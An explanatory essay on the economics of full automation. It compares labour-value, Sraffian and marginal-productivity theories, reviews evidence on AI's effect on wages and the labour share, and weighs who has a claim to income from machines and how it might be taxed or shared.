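Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, worry about the opposite problem, too little saving. Workers' savings fund some of the investment that automation requires, but automation reduces the wages that workers save from. Edhan and Hellman define breakaway as the point at which saving from the income of machines and "artificial labour" (AI and robots that do human work) can pay for further automation without workers' savings.

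Suppose total income is 100. Owners receive 30 from ordinary capital and 20 from artificial labour, and workers receive 50 in wages. If owners save 30% of their income, they save 15. Continuing to automate costs 18 a year, so they still need 3 from workers. Suppose more automation then raises the income from artificial labour to 35 and lowers wages to 35. Owners now save 19.5, enough to cover the 18 themselves, so breakaway has occurred. It would occur even if total income fell to 96 and was divided in the same proportions, since owners would still save 18.7. Edhan and Hellman prove that automation can support breakaway while reducing output, because it moves income to the people who finance it.

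They also find that, if the range of automated tasks stays the same, adding artificial labour reduces total wages only when the elasticity of substitution between people and artificial labour is above 1 divided by ordinary capital's share of income, or 3.3 in this example. Jobs that combine many tasks disappear late. If each job has ten essential tasks, drawn at random, about 65% of jobs still need a person when machines do 90% of all tasks, and about 10% still do when machines do 99%. Total wages can go to zero while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises, so a small group of well-paid workers could remain among the customers.

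These are theoretical results, and Edhan and Hellman do not estimate when breakaway might happen. They fix the share each group saves and let saving pay for investment, so the model cannot produce the shortage of demand that worried Kalecki.

Wossnig explicitly rules out such a shortage. In his simulation, the economy always produces as much as it can, and investment absorbs whatever households, government and foreigners do not buy. Households spend 85% of their income from work and 35% of their income from capital. This spending comes to 72.5% of total income when workers receive 75% of it, roughly their share at the start. It falls to 55% when workers receive 40%, which is where the labour share settles if no new tasks for people appear. Something else must then absorb the difference of 17.5% of income. Households also spend 3% of their wealth each period, and in the simpler version of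 the model capital grows from about three times output to between eight and ten times, so spending out of wealth could fill much of the gap. Investment absorbs the rest. If owners did not want that many machines, equipment would instead sit idle, as Kalecki describes.

Unemployment in the simulation ranges from 10–20% of the workforce, if enough new tasks appear, to nearly half, if none do and most displaced workers stay out of work. Output is the same in either case if the labour share is the same, because Wossnig calculates unemployment from the labour share and does not let it affect production. People without work live on a state benefit, so whether they can buy anything depends on taxes, not on the level of demand.

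## What does the evidence so far say?

No economy is close to full automation, and progress towards it may reveal little about what happens at the end. In the machine–corn economy, cutting the workers in every method by 99% left the labour share at 76%, but automating the last 1% reduced it to zero. In Restrepo's example with bookkeepers and nurses, the wage doubled and the labour share stayed at 50% as compute grew from 100 to 400 units. Beyond 400 units, more compute no longer raised the wage, and the labour share fell.

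AI also does little of the world's work so far. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, estimates that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of the tasks in the American economy, weighted by pay. People used it about 10% of the times they did those tasks, which comes to 1.4% of all work.

The theories do make different predictions about things economists can already measure.

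| Measurement | Labour theory of value | Sraffa's theory | Marginal productivity theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit rate in heavily automated industries | Low in the simplest version; the same as elsewhere if prices move surplus value between industries | The same as elsewhere | The same as elsewhere, apart from differences in risk |
| Profit rate in the whole economy | Falls as machines replace workers, unless machines get cheaper or surplus value per worker rises | Rises unless workers win the gains | Depends on how fast savers add capital |
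| Wages where machines could do the job | The cost of workers' customary standard of living | Whatever workers can bargain for, up to the cost of the machines | The worker's marginal product, which cannot exceed the cost of the machines |
| Labour share | Falls as surplus value per worker rises | Falls when workers lose bargaining power | Depends on the elasticity of substitution and on which tasks machines can do |
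| Rental price of a machine | No separate prediction | Enough to replace the machine and earn the going profit rate | The machine's marginal product |

Rental prices are the hardest of these to check. Most firms own their equipment, so statisticians have to infer its rental price from the income left after wages. Cloud companies publish hourly prices for chips, but during a shortage those prices include quasi-rents. Once supply has caught up with demand, Sraffa's theory and marginal productivity theory predict the same rental price, so the published prices would not help distinguish between them.

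### Profit rates

In the simplest version of the labour theory, each industry keeps the surplus value that its own workers create, so an industry with few workers and many machines should have a low profit rate. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Returns for Domestic Nonfinancial Business* (2026) reports profits, including interest, as a percentage of the value of produced assets such as buildings, equipment and software. The table gives its American figures for 2024, along with assets per dollar of net output, calculated from the same data.

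| Industry | Assets per dollar of net output | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | $12.60 | 3.0% |
| Mining | $8.20 | 5.0% |
| Information | $3.60 | 10.9% |
| Durable goods manufacturing | $3.00 | 6.6% |
| Professional and business services | $0.64 | 35.4% |
| Construction | $0.43 | 80.7% |

This pattern seems to support the simple version, but much of it has other causes. The industry figures count the whole income of self-employed people as profit, including what they would otherwise earn as wages, and many builders and consultants work for themselves. Regulators limit what utilities can charge. An industry can also own a lot of pipes and pylons without having automated. Makers of nondurable goods, such as food and chemicals, have about as many assets per dollar of output as makers of durable goods, but their profit rate was 16.0%. A lasting gap between profit rates would count against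 the assumption, shared by Sraffa and Marx, that competition equalises them, but it would not show that labour is the source of profit.

Figures for nonfinancial corporations avoid the problem of self-employment. Their profit rate before tax peaked at 13.6% in the mid-1960s, fell to 6.9% in 1982 and again in 2001, recovered to 11.4% in 2021, and was 10.7% in 2024.

The profit rate has not fallen steadily since 1970, and Marx's formula allows this if profits rise enough relative to wages. Between 2004 and 2024, corporations' assets rose by about 14% relative to wages (counting taxes on production with wages), which on its own would have lowered the profit rate. But profits rose by about a third relative to wages, so the profit rate rose from 9.1% to 10.7%. This counts against Song's assumption that each hour of work yields a fixed surplus. It does not refute Marx's law, under which surplus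 value cannot go on rising fast enough to offset the growth in assets for ever. Kliman's interpretation would also require valuing machines at the price firms paid for them, whereas the Bureau values them at replacement cost.

### Labour values and market prices

Marxist economists have also tested labour values directly. They use input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate the labour value of each industry's output, then compare it with the industry's sales. Anwar Shaikh reported in 1998 that American prices between 1947 and 1972 differed from labour values by only about 9% on average. Using British data, Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell found that labour content predicts prices better than oil or steel content does. Renaud and Cockshott rely on this finding.

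Kliman objected in 2002 that industry size produces the correlation. Suppose three industries' outputs contain 1 million, 10 million and 100 million hours of labour and sell for $20 million, $600 million and $3 billion respectively. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between hours and sales is 0.98, but only because bigger industries use more labour and sell more. Sales per hour of labour are $20, $60 and $30, so labour content is a poor guide to prices. When Kliman adjusted for industry size in American data from 1977 to 1997, he found no reliable evidence that labour values influenced prices.

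Cockshott and Cottrell replied that if industry size explained everything, oil and steel content should predict sales as well as labour content does. This is a fair answer to the claim that any input would work as well as labour. But every industry uses a lot of labour, whereas only some use much steel, so labour content tracks total costs more closely than steel content does, which could also explain why it predicts sales better.

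Even if a correlation survived all this, it would not help us choose between Marx and Sraffa, because Sraffa's prices are also close to labour values when industries use machines and labour in similar proportions. In the machine–corn economy, Sraffa's prices moved far from labour values only when the farms automated and the machine shops did not. The theories would be easier to tell apart in an economy where some industries employed almost nobody. If prices there still followed labour content, that would be evidence against Sraffa's equations.

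### A record low labour share

The American labour share was 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Real hourly pay rose by 0.7% over the year, but output per hour rose by 2.4%. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that corporate profits increased by $384 billion in the second quarter and another $206 billion in the third.

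A broader measure divides all employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, and International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) forecasts that 2026 will be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. A February article in Fortune (2026) gives 51.4% for a year earlier and 58% for 1980, while corporate profits rose from 6% to nearly 12% of gross domestic income.

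ITIF, a Washington think tank that works on technology policy, objects that rental income, not just profit, is growing faster than wages. Between early 2015 and early 2026, rental income grew by 92% and wages and salaries by 68%. ITIF blames the rise in rental income on a shortage of new housing. Gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, so the objection applies to the measure based on it. But it does not explain the record low in the nonfarm business series, which leaves out owner-occupied homes.

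AI cannot have caused most of the decline in the labour share. S&P Global (2026) puts the average share at 62.4% in the 1980s, 61.7% in the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020, so most of the fall came before firms used large language models. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) points to workers' bargaining position, which has weakened since the pandemic, when employers were scrambling to hire. Sraffa's followers would look for this kind of cause. A Marxist can call the decline a rise in the rate of surplus value, and a marginal productivity theorist can attribute it to automation or market power. The decline mainly counts against the Cobb–Douglas formula with fixed exponents, which implies a constant labour share under competition.

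### Krugman on investment and jobs

AI could reduce the labour share without replacing any workers. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in almost everything else, especially housing and manufacturing. A data centre uses a vast amount of capital but employs few people. The same money would create far more jobs if it were spent on a factory, an office building or a warehouse, so moving it to AI reduces the demand for labour. Krugman expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

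Trade figures fit part of this account. A September article in Fortune (2026) reports that American net imports of large computers, which include AI servers, rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to $450 billion a year. An imported server raises investment and imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing to American output when it arrives, and the work of making it is done abroad. The article also describes weak hiring and a housing market held back by high interest rates. Total hours worked in nonfarm businesses rose only 0.2% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

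Weak hiring alone does not show that Krugman is right, because higher productivity from AI could also cause it. Demand for labour should recover when data-centre construction slows and interest rates fall if crowding out is the cause, but stay weak if firms need fewer people because AI does their work. Either way, we can't tell from today's figures whether wages would survive full automation. If Krugman is right, the figures would look much the same even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

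### Cheaper machines and industrial robots

Economists had a similar debate in the 2010s. In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that the labour share of companies around the world had fallen by about five percentage points since 1975. They attributed roughly half of the fall to cheaper capital goods, especially computers. Across countries, the labour share had fallen further where the price of capital goods had dropped more. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.25, high enough for cheaper machines to raise capital's share.

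Most later estimates of the elasticity are below 1, in which case cheaper machines should have raised the labour share. Researchers have since proposed other causes of its fall, including the rise of very large companies that spend little of their revenue on wages, higher returns to housing, and a change in how statisticians count spending on software and research. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo emphasised automation itself, which can lower the labour share at any elasticity because it moves whole tasks from people to machines. In their estimates, as Korinek and colleagues summarise them, new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987 but were only about half as numerous between 1987 and 2017.

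Acemoglu and Restrepo also studied industrial robots, comparing American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who compared industries in 17 countries, found that robots raised productivity without a significant effect on total hours worked. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots displaced. Studies of individual firms often find that those that buy robots hire more staff, partly because they win business from competitors that don't buy them.

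These results are evidence against the simple claims that automation always raises wages and that it always reduces total employment. We can infer little from them about self-replicating machines, because people designed, built and installed all of these robots, and displaced workers could move to jobs that no robot could do.

### Wages and jobs exposed to AI

Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated in 2024 that computer vision would save American firms money on only 23% of the work it could do, measured by wages. One of their examples was a small bakery whose five bakers spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating this would save about $14,000 a year in wages, less than the system would cost. AI has become much cheaper and more capable since then, so the 23% is out of date, but it shows how far adoption can lag behind feasibility.

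The best-known evidence that AI is already replacing people concerns young workers. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no similar fall. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) relies on this study for its statement that entry-level workers in exposed jobs have seen weaker employment growth. Danish records, however, showed almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours in exposed occupations up to 2024. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues described the effects on the labour market as relatively muted and the evidence on starting wages as mixed.

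Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted by hiring fewer people, with little change in pay. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so steady pay for people who still have jobs is weak evidence against the prediction that machines limit wages. Better evidence against it would be a job for which employers kept hiring people at the old wage for years after machines could do it more cheaply.

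### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues model how different rates of AI progress would affect income by 2030. In their model, either people or capital can do each piece of work. AI can automate cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, or help people do it, but it does not affect physical work. Different kinds of work are hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5. When the rental price of capital rises by 1%, the amount of capital grows by 3%.

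In the extreme scenario, AI takes part in about half of all cognitive work and does 90% of that half without a human worker, and people get no new tasks.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
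| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Return on capital after depreciation (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Total labour income barely changes in the extreme scenario, because labour's share falls from 60% to 45.2% while output rises by 32.4%. Owners of capital receive almost all of the gain. The wage bill for cognitive jobs falls by 31%, and the wage bill for other jobs rises by nearly the same amount. Wages in those other jobs are 33.6% higher than without AI, because their work is still scarce while everything else has become more plentiful.

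The finding that total labour income stays unchanged depends on an assumption about how much capital owners add when its rental rate rises. If a 1% higher rental rate brought only 1% more capital, GDP would rise by 21.3%, the labour share would drop to 41.2%, and total labour income would be about 17% lower than without AI. If any amount of capital were available at the old return, labour income would be about 17% higher. The assumed response lies between these two cases.

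The scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. They also provide no test of marginal productivity theory against its rivals, because the model is built on that theory. But they link measurable quantities, so the model can be checked against data. If AI were doing 30% of all tasks by 2030, mostly without people, and the labour share were still near 60%, the model would be wrong about something important, such as how many new tasks people get.

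### How far does Tabarrok's arithmetic go?

The economist Alex Tabarrok saw the extreme scenario as support for his argument that labour income need not fall when labour's share does. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he runs Anthropic's model over ten years and finds that, by the end of that period, workers as a group need a transfer to avoid losing only in the modest scenario.

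Some workers would still lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income in the extreme scenario would take about 9% of GDP in 2030, and they say transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent. Tabarrok thinks this is too pessimistic because, over ten years, accountants can retire and young people can train as nurses instead, so fewer people need to change occupation. Governments could also shift taxes from wages to consumption. If workers do 45% of the consuming, each dollar shifted saves them a dollar in wage tax and costs them 45 cents in consumption tax, a net gain of 55 cents. He adds that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, while the economy was shrinking.

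The arithmetic is correct, but it requires a larger GDP as the labour share falls. Keeping labour income at 60 requires a GDP of 133 if the labour share is 45%, 600 if it is 10% and 6,000 if it is 1%, and no GDP is large enough if the share is zero.

Wages can be good even when the labour share is very small. In Restrepo's example, the share fell to 1% while the wage stayed at twice its original level, but the wage was held up by the cost of replacing a nurse, not by growth in output. In the automated machine–corn economy, the cost of replacing a worker keeps the wage below its old level however many machines the owners build. More output then lowers the labour share without restoring the lost income.

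The extreme scenario also leaves out robots, and physical work keeps total labour income from falling in it. AI cannot do the jobs of builders, cleaners and carers, so they gain what office workers lose. Under full automation, machines could do those jobs too, and the cost of the machines would limit the wages of both groups.

Tabarrok's tax proposal would also stop working, since people who earn no wages gain nothing from a cut in wage taxes. He is right that a much larger economy could afford to compensate them, but the compensation would have to replace all their income from work.

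## Who has a claim to the income when almost no one works for it?

Compensation on that scale would have to come from the people who own the machines and the land, so it matters whether they have a right to keep their income. The theories explain why they receive it, but this doesn't justify it, since an economist could explain a burglar's income too. In the automated machine–corn economy, for example, the price equations imply that the owners of 72 machines get 120 bushels a period, but not that they have a right to keep them.

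### Clark's rule

Clark thought that marginal productivity theory came close to providing both. He took seriously the charge that employers rob workers of what they produce, and wrote that if it were true, "every right-minded man should become a socialist". He answered that competition gives workers, owners of capital and entrepreneurs what each creates, so none has a grievance. He called this the honesty of an economic system and distinguished it from its beneficence, which depends on whether people's incomes are growing. In his view, a system's right to exist depends on its honesty alone. He conceded that one could still ask whether people should receive what they create or what they need, but he left that question to "pure ethics".

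Clark claimed that each input earns what it creates. On the farm with 100 workers and 100 machines, each worker earned 1 bushel, and with 400 machines each worker earned 2. By Clark's reckoning, the workers now create twice as much, though they work exactly as before. We also can't divide the harvest into the workers' part and the machines' part. With 100 machines, losing one worker reduces the harvest by 1 bushel, but losing all the workers reduces it to nothing, and the same is true of the machines. Knight (1966), in *Abstract Economics as Absolute Ethics*, wrote that economists had long recognised Clark's claim as fallacious, because competition at best pays an input roughly what one more unit of it adds. He also thought that what people can produce depends much more on biological and social inheritance than on their own past efforts.

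Full automation removes the first difficulty, because if land is free and machines do everything, nothing else contributes to output and 36 machines produce exactly half as much as 72. Clark's rule is about people, though, and a machine's product doesn't come from its owner's effort. Clark credited the product to the owner by treating the provision of capital as a way of producing, but an owner whose machines build and farm by themselves provides little more than permission to use them.

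Suppose one of two sisters inherits 36 machines and the other inherits none. The first receives 60 bushels a period and the second receives nothing, although neither has ever worked. Clark's rule gives no reason for the difference. The heir's claim depends on her parents' right to leave her the machines. They may have built the first machine themselves, but after ten periods of reinvesting everything they would have had 1,024, all but the first made by machines. Marginal productivity theory neither supports nor undermines such claims about property and inheritance.

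The second sister's case also passes Clark's honesty test, since she creates nothing and gets nothing. Knight thought that a society that came close to paying everyone by productivity alone would be "socially intolerable". He pointed out that an infant produces nothing but has rights as a consumer. Under full automation, nearly everyone without property would be in the same position.

### Profit as unpaid labour

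Marx's objection to profit also concerns what people produce. Workers are not paid for the hours in which they produce surplus value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that they accept this because they own no means of production and would otherwise starve.

We can follow this unpaid labour through the machine–corn economy, starting from a wage of 1 bushel. At that wage, the farms automate before the machine shops do.

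| | Workers | Unpaid labour (worker-periods) | Profit (bushels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50 | 29.2 | 70 |
| Farms automated | 24 | 19.2 | 96 |
| Everything automated | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Unpaid labour falls to zero while profit rises to the whole harvest. If exploitation is measured by unpaid labour, employers can therefore end it by dismissing all their workers. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly concludes that unemployed people may be oppressed but are not exploited unless someone gains from their having no work. Marxists reply that employers do gain, because competition from the unemployed holds wages down and makes it easier to exploit people who still have jobs. But this gain requires some people to have jobs, and under full automation no one does.

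The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 1979 that the charge of exploitation does not depend on the labour theory of value. In that theory, a good's value depends on the labour now needed to make it, not on the labour actually spent. If a tailor takes ten hours to make a coat and a new method then cuts the time needed to five, the coat loses half its value, even though the tailor spent ten. Cohen concluded that labour does not create value, but that workers create the coat, which has value, and capitalists take some of that value without having made anything. Marxist-Humanist Initiative's *Marx Systematically Exploited by Burgis* objects that theories built on Cohen's argument keep Marx's name but replace his account with a complaint about unjust income distribution.

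Cohen's charge that owners exploit workers does not depend on the labour theory of value, but it does require that workers make the goods. If no one works to make them, owners are not taking anything from the people who made them.

Cohen also noticed that Marxists share with Clark the assumption that workers rightfully own the value they produce. According to Rodgers in *Exploitation as Theft*, Cohen held that calling profit theft relies on this assumption, since you can steal from people only what is rightfully theirs. This worried him because a government that taxes workers to support children or the sick would then be stealing too. Someone who wants to help people who can no longer earn a living therefore has a reason to avoid the assumption, whether it comes from Marx or from Clark.

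Wright expects the dispute over who or what is responsible for output to become a historical curiosity once machines match every human power. But he assumes that people will have escaped the rule of capital by then. If a few people still owned the machines, everyone could agree that machines produced the output and still disagree about who should receive it.

### Roemer's test

The economist John Roemer defined exploitation in terms of ownership rather than work. In *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?*, Roemer (1985) proposed that it should mean the distributional effects of an unjust inequality in productive assets. To test for it, he imagined a group withdrawing from society. In the test's simplest form, the rest of society exploits the group if the group would be better off leaving with an equal share per person of the productive assets, and everyone else would be worse off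 with their own equal share. *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation* (Roemer 1992) adds a third condition, that everyone else would be worse off if the group left with only what it owns now.

Suppose 10 people own all the machines in the machine–corn economy and 50 own none. The table compares full automation with the earlier case in which 24 people worked in the machine shops for 1 bushel each. In both cases, people replace the machines that wear out.

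| Bushels per period | Nobody works (72 machines) | 24 people work (48 machines) |
|---|---|---|
| People without machines, now | 0 | 24 |
| The same people, with an equal share of machines | 100 | At least 67 |
| Owners, now | 120 | 96 |
| Owners, with an equal share of machines | 20 | 13 |
| Owners, if the others left with nothing | 120 | 80 |

Under full automation, an equal share is 1.2 machines, which would give each person 2 bushels a period without work, more than the 1.67 bushels anyone could earn by working. The first two conditions hold in both cases.

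The third condition holds only where people work. There, the owners would lose 16 bushels if the workers left, because each worker saves them machine services worth 1.67 bushels and receives 1 bushel. When nobody works, the owners would lose nothing if the other 50 people disappeared, so they exploit those people by Roemer's simpler test but not by his fuller one. Veneziani (2008) reports in *Exploitation, inequality, and power* that Roemer later required exploiters to gain from the labour of the people they exploit, which also rules out exploitation here.

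Without the extra conditions, as Veneziani notes, the inhabitants of one island could count as exploiting those of another they had never met, simply by owning more. Veneziani argues that exploitation also requires some kind of power over the other person. Owners of machines have power over people without them, since the law lets them keep hungry people off the farms, but they don't use it to get work out of anyone. Polak (2008), in *Class, Surplus, and the Division of Labour*, objects to theories like Roemer's that if only ownership mattered, the classes would simply be the rich and the poor. Under full automation, however, those would roughly be the classes.

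Whether we call this exploitation seems less important than whether it is unjust, and Roemer's test cannot settle that. In one of his examples, Andrea has a big machine and Bob a small one. Bob could make a living with his own machine, but he can earn the same living with less effort by working for Andrea, who lives on the profit. Roemer considers Bob exploited only because he assumes the unequal distribution of machines was unjust to begin with. A defender of the owners can accept all the table's numbers and still ask why anyone is due 1.2 machines.

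### The case for owners

According to Veneziani, Roemer traces unequal ownership either to robbery and plunder or to things people deserve no credit for, such as luck and saving habits that society shaped. Owners can reply that they or their parents went without things in order to save.

Saving is a real sacrifice, but it may justify only part of the return. Someone who gives up 1.67 bushels to buy a machine in the automated economy has machines worth 3.33 bushels at the end of the period. If a 5% return would have persuaded them to wait, 1.75 bushels would have been enough, and the other 1.58 are a bonus. More saving by other people does not shrink the bonus, because technology keeps the profit rate at 100%. It is also harder to blame people for not saving if they have never had a wage to save from. Veneziani shows that letting people save can make exploitation disappear over time in a version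 of Roemer's model, but the people in that model can work.

Owners may also have a claim because they took risks. Knight thought profit comes from uncertainty that nobody can insure against, but according to Econlib's *Annotated Bibliography of Frank Knight*, he also thought an entrepreneur's success depends on luck. Someone who invested in robots before anyone knew whether they would work has a better claim to a high return than someone who buys them once one machine reliably makes two others. An inventor who reduces the number of machines needed to make one machine from 0.7 to 0.5 has a claim to some of the saving, but not to every machine that other people make by the new method. If machines do the inventing, the owners of those machines again have to explain why they deserve the credit for it.

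None of these arguments gives a strong claim to landowners, who could receive 96 of the 120 bushels if farmland ran short. Nobody invented the land, and saving produced only improvements to it, such as drains.

Another defence rests on how owners got their property, not on what they contributed. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly, or received as a gift or in exchange from someone who was entitled to it. The sister with 36 machines then needs no merit of her own to claim their income. Automation does not weaken this argument, because her entitlement never depended on her working.

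But it does require a clean history, and Nozick accepted that past injustices call for correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses Thomas Hodgskin, a nineteenth-century liberal who also believed in a natural right to property, but only in what people produce by their own labour. He thought that much of the property of landlords and capitalists came from violence, conquest and theft, and that the law merely protected it. If he was right about a family's land, machines bought with the rent would not have a clean history either.

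### Inherited knowledge and training data

Owners of machines also depend on knowledge they did not produce. Dollars & Sense's *The Undeserving Rich* gives the example of the investor Warren Buffett, who has said that society is responsible for much of what he has earned. The article draws on Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly, who argue that knowledge from past generations is a common inheritance. According to Dollars & Sense's *Unjust Deserts by Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly*, they take from Ricardo the idea that outside forces create rent, and from John Stuart Mill and others the judgment that such income should belong to society. They add that people in a more advanced society owe more to earlier generations and can each claim less as their own.

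Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, replies that inherited knowledge does not justify redistribution and that Alperovitz and Daly misapply the concept of justice. One difficulty for their argument is that using knowledge does not use it up. An engineer who designs a robot with calculus leaves just as much calculus for everyone else, and so may owe them nothing for it. Marginal productivity theory can explain why calculus has no price, but it cannot establish whether its users owe a debt. Alperovitz and Daly's argument seems better at rebutting owners who say they earned everything themselves than at proving that everyone else earned an equal share.

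People whose writing trained AI systems have a more direct claim, since many of them are alive and companies used their work. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) contrasts the trillions of dollars in revenue that AI companies hope for with the low billions that the people who built this common stock of knowledge are now expected to receive. Most of that money would come from a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and book authors. The paper also considers the reply that AI gives something back, including new mathematics.

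Not everyone has published anything, however. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back, and asks whether this could include fishers, farmers and young children. It offers common ownership of natural resources as another basis for a universal claim, but leaves open how much people are owed. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues from similar premises that people should have access to AI as they have access to libraries, because knowledge ultimately belongs to the public, which is why patents and copyrights expire. Such access would not by itself give anyone an income.

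A payment for data might not amount to much either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that a 1% levy on India's digital economy would raise about 203 rupees a year for each resident. It says that schemes to pay people for their data fail on the same arithmetic, because one person's data adds so little. This argument has the same problem as Clark's rule. Removing one person's writing would hardly change a language model, but removing everyone's would leave nothing to train it on. The marginal value of one person's data is therefore a poor guide to what contributors are owed as a group. The payment is also small partly because of the assumed rate, and a 10% levy would raise ten times as much.

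### Which claims need a theory of distribution?

Clark's claim depends on marginal productivity theory. If Sraffa is right that an economy with workers could have any of a range of wages and profit rates, neither labour nor capital has a separate product that anyone could deserve. Marx's charge that workers go unpaid for part of their labour depends on the labour theory of value, while Cohen's version depends only on people making the goods. Neither version applies to an economy without workers.

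Roemer's test requires only the methods of production and a list of who owns what, so followers of all three theories would fill in the table with the same numbers. They could still disagree about whether equal shares are the right standard. Arguments that owners have a claim to income because they saved or took risks require a theory of what return they would have accepted. Without one, we can't tell how much of their income is compensation and how much is a bonus.

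Nozick's defence and the common-inheritance argument need no theory of distribution. Economists can estimate how much income is at stake, but not who is entitled to it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), which models taxes on automation, states that its equations do not establish that anyone should share the gains, or who should receive them. Its list of possible claimants includes workers, writers, and communities in other countries that supply the energy and minerals.

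## Which proposals for sharing income does each theory support?

Governments could give people without work a share of the income by taxing owners, spreading ownership or making firms hire people. The people who pay a tax may not be the ones who end up poorer, because prices and wages can change in response. Economists call the final division of the burden the tax's incidence. Incidence depends heavily on whether machines still need workers, so full automation changes much of what economists usually say about it.

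### Basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) report in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that trials have generally found little effect on how much people work, but that no country has adopted a basic income permanently. In the automated machine–corn economy with 10 owners and 50 other people, paying everyone 1 bushel a period would take 60 of the 120 bushels.

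The payment could also affect wages, but the theories differ on how. In Sraffa's theory, people who can afford to refuse a bad job can bargain for better pay, so a wage of 1 bushel might rise, though not above 1.67. In marginal productivity theory, wages rise only if some people stop working, which makes labour scarcer, and machines cannot replace them at a constant cost. D'Orlando mentions that the payment could also lower wages, because people who can already live on it can accept wages below subsistence and so compete with robots. In Samuelson's robot example, the wage fell to 0.8 bushels, but a person needed 1 to live. Giving all 400 people the missing 0.2 would cost 80 bushels, less than the 100-bushel rise in rent.

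A fixed payment soon becomes a trivial share of income in a growing economy. If output grows by 50% a period, a payment of 1 bushel per person falls from half of total income to less than 1% in ten periods. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest tying the payment to income from capital. The government also has to fund the payment. In one of Wossnig's simulations, a government promises a universal income without taxing enough to pay for it, and its debt grows explosively.

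### Why workers usually pay part of a profit tax

AI companies have suggested taxing capital more. According to *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, OpenAI has proposed relying more on taxes on capital gains, corporate income and lasting returns from AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects taxes "on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies".

The usual objection, which Albrecht raised against Trammell and Patel, is that workers end up paying the tax. On the farm with 100 workers and 100 machines, each worker and each machine earns 1 bushel. If the government takes half of what machines earn, and savers supply machines only if they keep 1 bushel from each, then each machine must earn 2 bushels before tax. Machines earn that much only when the farm is down to 25 of them.

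| | Machines | Harvest | Wages | Tax revenue | Owners' income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50% tax | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Owners earn as much per machine as before. Workers lose 50 bushels because they have fewer machines to work with, and the tax raises only 25, so they are worse off even if the government gives them all of it. Albrecht adds that the more easily firms can switch between machines and workers, the more the stock of machines shrinks. He also points out that governments cannot solve this by all setting the same tax rate, because people can avoid the tax by saving less, wherever they live.

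This argument doesn't hold in the automated machine–corn economy, where wages don't depend on the number of machines per worker. A 50% tax on profits halves the owners' return from 100% to 50%, but the highest wage is still 1.67 bushels. If owners reinvest everything they keep, the stock of machines grows by 50% a period instead of 100%.

Sraffa's equations and marginal productivity theory both give this result. Under the labour theory of value, there would be no surplus value to tax, yet the government could still collect 60 bushels.

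Taxing capital would slow growth, which would hurt both owners and future recipients of the revenue. Trammell and Patel accept that such taxes would do more damage to growth under full automation than they do now, because growth would then depend on saving rather than mainly on better labour-saving technology.

### When capital can leave

Workers avoid the burden of the tax only if it is still worthwhile for someone to make machines without human labour. If owners everywhere pay the tax and will accept a return of 5%, it stays worthwhile until the tax rate passes 95%.

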